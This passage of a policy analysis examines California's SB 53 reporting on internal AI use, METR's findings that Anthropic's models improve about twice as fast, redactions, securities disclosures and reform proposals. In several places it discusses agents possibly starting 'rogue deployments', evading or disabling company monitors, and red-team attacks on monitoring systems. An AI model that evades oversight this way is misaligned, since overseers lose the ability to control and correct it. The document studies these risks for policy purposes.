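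OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models have no tiers and no sections matching the four categories. OpenAI instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the framework's highest rating.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. That answer could be reasonable for cyberattacks, which OpenAI assessed under another name, but it is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess.

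OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If so, it seems to have left them out of its transparency reports, which must summarize such assessments. If it didn't assign them, it seems to have violated its framework. It would have a good defense if the framework lets it use the older assessments in place of new ones. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question.

The Midas Project could make this case because both the promise and the system cards were public. Nobody outside OpenAI and Cal OES can make a similar case about an internal-use summary. The Midas Project also can't sue for SB 53's penalty, so the Attorney General would have to decide whether to sue.

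### Do companies have much reason to mislead?

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check. But they think developers have "only weak incentives to mislead", because regulators can use a company's published claims against it if those claims turn out to be false.

This argument is fairly convincing for outright lies. Several people usually know the truth, any of them may leave the company, and an investigator could later compare the summary with internal messages. A proven lie to a state agency would also hurt a company far more through lawsuits and lost trust than through the fine. The fine adds little deterrence. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, the expected fine for a single false statement would be at most $100,000.

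But the argument depends on a record that people can read and compare with the facts. Charnock and colleagues point to the public framework, whereas the summaries are confidential. If a company has written only that its safeguards are "adequate", the record contains little that anyone could disprove.

A company also has legal ways to avoid reporting bad news. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, in case they find something they must disclose. Confidentiality should reduce that pressure in California. But a company that suspects its research agents could evade its monitors might still decide not to test them, and its next summary would be truthful. Officials should probably worry more about missing assessments and empty wording than about lies.

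### Who would judge a summary?

Spotting empty wording takes expertise, and there is little public information about how much Cal OES has. The agency mainly prepares for and responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. One AI policy researcher, Michael Chen, is known to work there. He helped write the Carnegie report while at the University of Oxford. The agency hasn't said how many people read the summaries or whether any of those readers have worked on frontier models.

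The recommendations that the Governor of California released in November include mandatory independent verification. Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman advised on them as outside experts, but that doesn't mean any of them can see the summaries.

Another new California law, SB 813, sets up a system of state-approved auditors, but companies don't have to use them. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the criteria for approving the auditors are due by 1 May 2027.

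New York's first full-time hire at DIGIT previously worked in compliance at an AI security company. That background should help the office notice a late or incomplete filing. To judge whether an agent could get past a company's monitors, DIGIT will also need people who have built or attacked such systems.

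## What have other channels shown that these filings have not?

Only a few state officials receive an internal-use summary. The public instead learned about research automation in 2026 from an outside evaluator, reports that companies chose to publish, and the paperwork for Anthropic's share sale. These sources showed that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, and that the company believed it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. They showed much less about the other developers.

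### An evaluator inside four companies

METR has seen internal use more closely than any other outsider. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR staff examine their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March, including the raw reasoning that the models write out as they work. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used the models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge.

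SB 53 requires developers to report on almost the same risk, that a model used internally circumvents oversight. METR's assessment also fell in the first quarter for which companies owed California a summary. Four of the five companies on Winshell's list may therefore have been describing the same models to Cal OES at about the same time, but only METR's assessment is public. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the report.

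The pilot assessed whether agents might misbehave, not how much research they did. METR came closer to addressing the second question when it checked Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low.

Anthropic's case that the risk from automated R&D was very low relied partly on a survey of employees who used its models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR also thought the sample was too small, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic's report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic's case relied substantially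 on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

An official with a one-page summary could not have found the miscounted answer, or known that the monitoring existed.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's second project at Anthropic was much larger. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this time METR neither requested nor received access to try unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

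The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Anthropic also gave METR scores for unreleased models, and the date each model became available to most employees. An outsider relying on launch dates would miss models that were never released, and would date the others later than when most employees got access.

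Scores since October 2025 have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

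The benchmarks alone make a doubling plausible but far from certain. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice" after also weighing evidence that the public can't see, and said that 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that restriction and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

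Working out how much of the speed-up came from AI was harder. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but thought other non-AI factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled overall, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

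*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) extrapolates from this to full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors) in perhaps less than a year. But Mowshowitz calls the extrapolation naive, and the trend is a poor basis for predicting a date because it could be 1.1 or 2.9 times the old rate.

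### What a doubling implies about researchers

METR's result is also relevant to the dispute over how much AI must speed up researchers before progress doubles. Anthropic estimated roughly fortyfold, and Redwood Research estimated roughly fivefold.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, calculates how much faster algorithms would have to improve to double the overall pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, the yearly gain is 81-fold instead of ninefold. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply a 27-fold gain instead of their usual threefold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

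Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so discovery speeds up less than their labor does. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises that last figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 12-fold on average. This fits Cotra's figure and is well below fortyfold, so Anthropic's estimate now looks much too high. The agreement isn't strong evidence for Cotra's model, though. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The model's result also depends mostly on the assumption that labor and computing matter equally. If labor counted for a third instead of half, the necessary speed-up would be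 eight to 27 times.

Outsiders had tried to estimate the speed-up without special access. In July, METR (2026) did so using Anthropic's published figures on code, and one version of its calculation gave 2.3 to 2.7 times. The result depends on how much of the extra code is useful, and METR noted that internal data could at least partly settle that.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes forecasts for future models. Cotra adds that it also includes the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

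Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, replied publicly that he shared many of METR's conclusions and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

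That reason is serious because, if the evidence includes methods for automating research, publishing it could speed up the automation that worries people. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Even so, METR's assessment includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Its readers therefore know more about what is missing than anyone outside Cal OES knows about an internal-use summary.

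### Two versions of the August risk report

METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

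METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public version's "less than two" was accurate, and Anthropic had some reason to think its estimate was too high. But the company's threshold is a doubling, so readers most needed to know how close the figure was to two, and someone who saw only the public version might have assumed it was 1.3.

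The threshold also has other conditions, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models of 15 July hadn't crossed it. In November, Cotra thought that Anthropic had crossed it. These judgments are compatible because Cotra was using data up to October.

Under its own policy, Anthropic publishes such reports and aims to have credible outside parties review them. The company decides how much detail to include. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic published its staff's March estimate of a fourfold gain in productivity without explaining what it had asked them or how long they spent answering. In its 9 November system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic assessed only that model but promised to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

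### A threshold announced in a prospectus

The company-wide finding came a day later, in a document for investors. Anthropic had made its plans to sell shares public with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. It then revised what it said about accelerating research twice in 15 days, as Zinner found by comparing the versions:

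- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It also stated that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- **2 November:** It admitted that it had failed to notice such an acceleration in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported the next day.
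- **10 November:** It stated that it had met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress, and dropped the sentence about current models.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed that it had met one of its most important safety thresholds.

Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It was still evaluating the implications and promised further reports. Under its policy, it plans to respond by recording critical AI-development activity and using AI to look for threats from insiders, including AI systems. Its risk reports are meant to describe progress on these plans.

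### Why investors were told

A company that offers shares to the American public must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Research automation easily meets that test for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the original filing, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

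Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone lied or was careless. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't use that defense.

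This may explain the November changes. "We haven't designated any current model" could have stayed literally true after Anthropic decided it had met the threshold based on future models, but an investor could have taken it to mean that the threshold was still some way off. Anthropic hasn't explained the timing, and METR's assessment had come out five days earlier, so securities law may not have been the only reason.

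The potential damages are far larger than California's penalties. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes an offering of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Buyers can't recover more than the offering price, and usually recover only losses connected to the misstatement. But even a 1% loss across those shares would be about $600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

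Anthropic's finding rests on a forecast, and forecasts are harder to challenge in court than statements of fact. Established public companies have a statutory safe harbor for forward-looking statements, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings. Even without that protection, a sincere opinion isn't false merely because events turn out differently. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it, so Anthropic has a reason to be careful with the evidence as well as the conclusion.

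Investors' interests also differ from the public's. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else and that AI needs a second prospectus for them. A company selling shares may want its research to look as automated as possible, because investors hope to profit from the automation, but in a safety filing to Cal OES it would probably rather show that everything is under close human control. Comparing the two accounts would be a useful check on both.

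### Companies without a prospectus

A company that raises money privately doesn't have to file a public registration statement. Fraud law also covers private sales, but it doesn't require the company to publish what it tells investors. Anthropic was in this position until October. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, but the public couldn't read one until nearly five months later. If the company had stayed private, it could have waited until its next risk report to disclose the November finding.

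OpenAI's closest equivalent is the account of agent-workdays and research phases that it published in September. OpenAI chose those measures itself and doesn't have to update them when they change.

Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta are already publicly traded, so both must file quarterly and annual reports that cover material risks. Those reports may not include a statement like Anthropic's, because both companies earn most of their money from advertising. Either could argue that the pace of its AI research, or a threshold in its safety policy, isn't material to the business as a whole, though an investor who values the company mainly for its AI might disagree. A company that sells little besides AI would find that argument much harder to make.

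### Federal officials may know more

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the federal government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, argues that the government has created one in practice.

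This framework is poorly suited to internal use because the period counts back from a release. Staff could work with a model for six months before federal testers saw it, and a company might never have to offer them a model it kept for research. The testers would also learn mainly what the model can do, unless they asked what work the company had already given it.

The Trump administration's AI testing framework may well cover internal AI use, but outsiders can't tell. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

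### August to November 2026

The table lists what each channel disclosed about research automation at Anthropic. The California date assumes the company files on the default schedule.

| Date | Channel | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| August | Voluntary risk report | AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two |
| September | Voluntary measurements | Claude led about a quarter of research work in August |
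| About 1 October | SB 53 summary for July to September | Nothing |
| 26 October | S-1 filing | Anthropic might notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed one before, and might soon meet its threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment and review | Models were improving about twice as fast; the August report had understated this |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model probably didn't meet the threshold |
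| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold, based on expected progress |
| June to November | Federal framework | Nothing |

The summary due around 1 October should have covered at least part of the August risk report. If Anthropic included its private estimate of just under two and its view that the true figure might be higher, state officials would have known this about five weeks before METR published its review. If the company summarized only the public version, officials would have learned nothing new.

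A fuller summary might also have listed the models that only employees could use, with the date each became widely available inside the company. It could have included some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Anthropic objected that rivals might learn from that evidence, but Cal OES has to keep the summaries confidential. A forecast for the next generation of models would have been especially useful, because the November finding depended on expected progress.

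The finding came too late for that summary. On the default schedule, it would go in the summary due around 1 January 2027, more than seven weeks after investors could read the finding. Cal OES might have received it sooner if Anthropic interprets SB 53's "written updates" to include such findings.

A summary could add most to what is publicly known about the other large developers. METR's acceleration study covered only Anthropic, and Google has published little beyond the share of its code that AI generates. If Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI also filed for July to September, even a rough statement from each of how long its agents work without human steering would have let California compare the companies, which nobody outside them can do.

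## How might the duties change, and what are the objections?

The simplest way to make the filings more informative would be for a legislature or agency to list what an internal-use summary must contain. Other proposals would require companies to report sooner when their use of AI changes, or let outsiders check the reports. California's governor-elect has promised to start work on new legislation in January 2027, though Congress could still override the state duties.

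### A list of required facts

The four priority disclosures that Charnock and colleagues chose would make a good short list, especially the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews. California's legislature could add them to SB 53, and New York's new office could probably require them by rule.

The review share needs a careful definition, because a company can raise it without reviewing anything more. In the third quarter, experts at the fictional Northfield reviewed 3,040 changes and another 4,960 took effect without expert review, so the share was 38%. If Northfield had bundled those 4,960 changes into packages of ten, they would have counted as 496, and the share would have been 86%. A template could prevent this by also having companies report how much code changed with and without expert review.

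Officials would learn more from the indicators proposed in GovAI's September 2026 paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* It recommends that companies report how far they have automated research, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark are among the paper's many authors. Their authorship doesn't commit their employers to anything, but it makes it harder for either company to dismiss such reporting as unworkable.

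Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular report to a new section in system cards. A system card could cover only how internal models helped build one release, so research unconnected to that release might go unreported.

### Reporting when something changes

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or whenever a developer significantly changes its internal use, whichever is sooner. California's default interval is already about 90 days, so the main differences are that a company couldn't choose a longer one and that a significant change would bring the next report forward. Charnock and colleagues leave it to others to define "significant change" more precisely.

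Charnock and colleagues describe one possible definition, proposed by Delaney and colleagues (2026). A developer would publish a safety case, a structured argument that its internal use is safe enough, and report again when a change invalidates that argument. For example, an agent might gain a tool that lets it get around its monitors. A major jump in capability would call for a full report, while after a quarter with little change the developer could mostly reaffirm the old argument.

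This would catch the slow drift that SB 53 misses, as the similar trigger in the EU's Code does. But no state requires developers to publish a safety case, so a legislature would have to require that first. The company would still decide whether its own argument had failed.

A safety case can also remain valid as automation increases. If Northfield argued that its agents were safe because its monitors caught every serious violation, it could double the number of agents without necessarily weakening that argument. Charnock and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to report new uses on privileged tasks even when the old safety case covers the risk, but developers still wouldn't have to report an increase in an existing use.

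A numerical trigger would reveal the decline sooner. Suppose Northfield had to report whenever its review share had fallen by 10 percentage points since its last report. If the share fell evenly from 71% to 38% over 13 weeks, Northfield would report after about four, eight and twelve weeks. Officials would know about the decline within a month, but Northfield would have to write three extra reports in one quarter. Charnock and colleagues accept that frequent triggers could tempt companies to rush their reports or do them badly. A short notice giving the new figure and the reason for the change would probably be enough.

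### Letting outsiders check

An outside tester can find problems that a company can't report because it doesn't know about them. Charnock and colleagues note that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

GovAI suggests embedding auditors in frontier companies as one way to supervise them. These auditors could monitor a model during the months when only employees use it, whereas the yearly audits in Illinois will mostly review past records.

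In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and others conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment "ecosystem", make sure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and respond to potential recursive self-improvement. They think further policy should follow SB 53, but they value the law as a way to deal with an "evidence dilemma": acting too early could lock in policies that don't work, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. Reporting duties give policymakers evidence while they decide what to do next.

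This reasoning is weakest for recursive self-improvement. If AI sharply accelerated AI research, officials might have little time to act after receiving the evidence, and a quarterly summary without figures would hardly help them.

Audits may also be unable to cover everything that matters yet. In a June critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the plan relied on things that don't exist yet, including metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and a system of certified assessors. The institute expected these to take years to build. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

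Some checks don't need new metrics, though. To test a claim that human experts had reviewed 70% of changes, an auditor could pick 100 changes at random and check each one for evidence of expert review. The result would usually be within about 10 percentage points of the true share, close enough to expose a company whose true share was 38%. The auditor could also compare a summary with a list of every assessment the company had made. It is much harder to judge whether a safeguard would stop a determined agent, so a legislature could require simple checks now and add harder ones as the methods improve.

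### Objections and replies

Detailed reports could give away trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the share of computing power devoted to internal models might reveal a company's research strategy, and that other details could alert rivals to a new training run well before release. They suggest publishing only high-level versions, delaying publication, or sending the details only to regulators and auditors. SB 53's summaries are already confidential, so although they could leak, the objection applies mainly to information that companies would have to publish. At least some headline figures can't be very sensitive, since Anthropic has chosen to publish the share of research that Claude leads and OpenAI has published its agents' running time.

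Security is a similar worry, because describing a company's monitors could help a hacker or a misaligned model avoid them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish these safeguards from alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves in general. Describing the training will rarely reveal a specific weakness, so companies can say more about it in public. Details of safeguards could go through the secure channels that auditors in other industries already use. But an agency that held details of five companies' weak points would be an attractive target. This is a good reason for the agency to ask for figures such as the review share, and for auditors to examine the monitors' design on site.

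Publishing the figures might also make rivals speed up. A company that saw a competitor shift much of its computing power to research agents could feel forced to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures in non-public reports if publication might intensify the race. Confidentiality answers most of the objection, but it also keeps the most informative figures from the public. As a compromise, an agency could publish an industry-wide average after a delay of a few months. Competitors already know the general trend from company posts and Anthropic's prospectus, so an average would probably add little to the pressure.

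The objection about incentives is harder to answer. If companies must report the assessments they make, they may make fewer. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies are more open to reviews when the reviewers agree to keep the results confidential. Confidentiality helps with bad publicity, but an unfavorable result could still lead to trouble with the regulator.

A better answer is to change the duty. A legislature could require a minimum set of assessments, as the EU's Code does, and make a company say so if it had made none. It could also ask for facts that don't depend on an assessment. For example, Northfield could count from its code repository how many changes an expert had approved, even if it had never studied what that meant for risk.

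Another objection is the cost, which Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate. They expect most of it to come at the start, when a company draws up an inventory of its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Later reports should be fairly cheap for companies that already produce system cards and evaluation results, and a company could redact its confidential filing to produce a public one. Even a team costing $5 million a year would take only 1% of the revenue of a company at SB 53's threshold. Safety researchers' time may be scarcer than money, since the people best able to write the reports might otherwise be improving the safeguards. This supports a short list and a single template for all three states.

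### What California is considering

On 21 August 2026, a month after announcing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to call for changes to SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing a company's internal security controls.

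OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would include the Hugging Face attack, but not an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, unless its conduct could also compromise someone else's information. The request therefore covers some internal use, but only as a source of security incidents. Nothing in Constantin's account suggests that OpenAI asked for fuller internal-use summaries or for reports on how much research its models do.

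The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed on 18 September. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, explains that Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend, by 16 November, how to require outside safety evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the companies' frameworks. He also asked them how to expand incident reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The order itself didn't impose any new rules on developers. Legislators held a hearing in late October, while the agencies were still working on their recommendations.

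The California Governor's office released the recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The testing requirement could cover models that only employees use. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

Two of the recommendations concern research automation directly. One would require transparency into automated AI research, and the other would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Of all the changes under discussion in California, the transparency requirement would reveal the most about how far research automation has gone. Officials would also need that information to enforce a cap.

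If lawmakers copied the phrase "without human input", a company whose employees approved every step of a project that AI had designed might claim to be outside the definition, even if nobody had read the proposals closely. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions another approach, limiting the percentage of computing power that goes to research and development. Such a limit would be easier to define, but the state would need reliable figures on how each company divides its computing power, and SB 53 doesn't require them.

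Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Even so, new duties in a bill passed during the regular 2027 session would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it an urgency measure. Kuang reported that the recommendations could form the basis of a special session, and laws from a special session take effect about three months after it ends.

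The Department of Technology's recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, will be narrower because they concern only which models and developers SB 53 covers. An early version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers replaced that power with yearly advice from the department, according to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis. The department could still help by proposing an alternative to the revenue test, such as a test based on spending on computing power.

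### One federal rule or several state ones?

A federal law could undo much of this. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (pre-emption), and SB 53 has a clause under which it does not apply where that happens. The clause probably changes little, since the US Constitution would have the same effect without it.

Earlier attempts to block state AI laws had limited success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't override a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade judges. SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026, and no court appears to have blocked its reporting duties.

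Since the November elections, at least one prominent proposal in Congress would leave more room for state rules. Hashim and colleagues report that on 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act with a "federal floor" and a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. A floor normally sets a minimum and lets states require more, which a ceiling would prevent. Newsom has also asked Congress to adopt California's framework or use it as a floor.

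This category, like the separate one in Anthropic's June proposal, could make a study of research acceleration count as a risk assessment in its own right. Officials would benefit only if the law also required companies to report their assessments of internal use.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy announced another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but either bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Hashim and colleagues think the prospects for federal legislation in the next few months look grim, though far from hopeless, and that the states offer the best chance of fast action.

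There is a good case for a single federal duty. Each company would file one report instead of three, and officials could compare developers more easily because every report would use the same template. Congress could also close gaps such as the one in New York's act, which might not apply to a model used only in San Francisco. Federal agencies have more experience with classified information than Cal OES does, and they could read the filings alongside intelligence about foreign attempts to steal models.

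One argument for state duties is that they already exist. The White House, by contrast, chose not to publish the testing framework it announced in August, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. If Congress pre-empted the state laws before creating a federal duty, companies might no longer owe any American agency regular reports on internal use. A federal law could also cover less than SB 53 does. Kwon and Casper point out that under the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, officials could enforce the rules only when a company released a system, so they could not enforce them on a model that stayed inside the company.

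If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law and also barred states from requiring more, Illinois might be unable to require audits, and New York might be unable to specify what a summary must contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers SB 53 too weak to be a national standard and quotes Newsom's own comment that the bill "does a little, not enough."

A federal floor with a common template would avoid most of this. Companies would still face some duplicate filing, but states could add requirements as they learned what the summaries left out, and Congress could later adopt the ones that worked. Ziosi and others similarly hope that California's experience will give federal lawmakers real-world evidence. But California would first have to tell them something about the summaries it receives, which it hasn't done yet.
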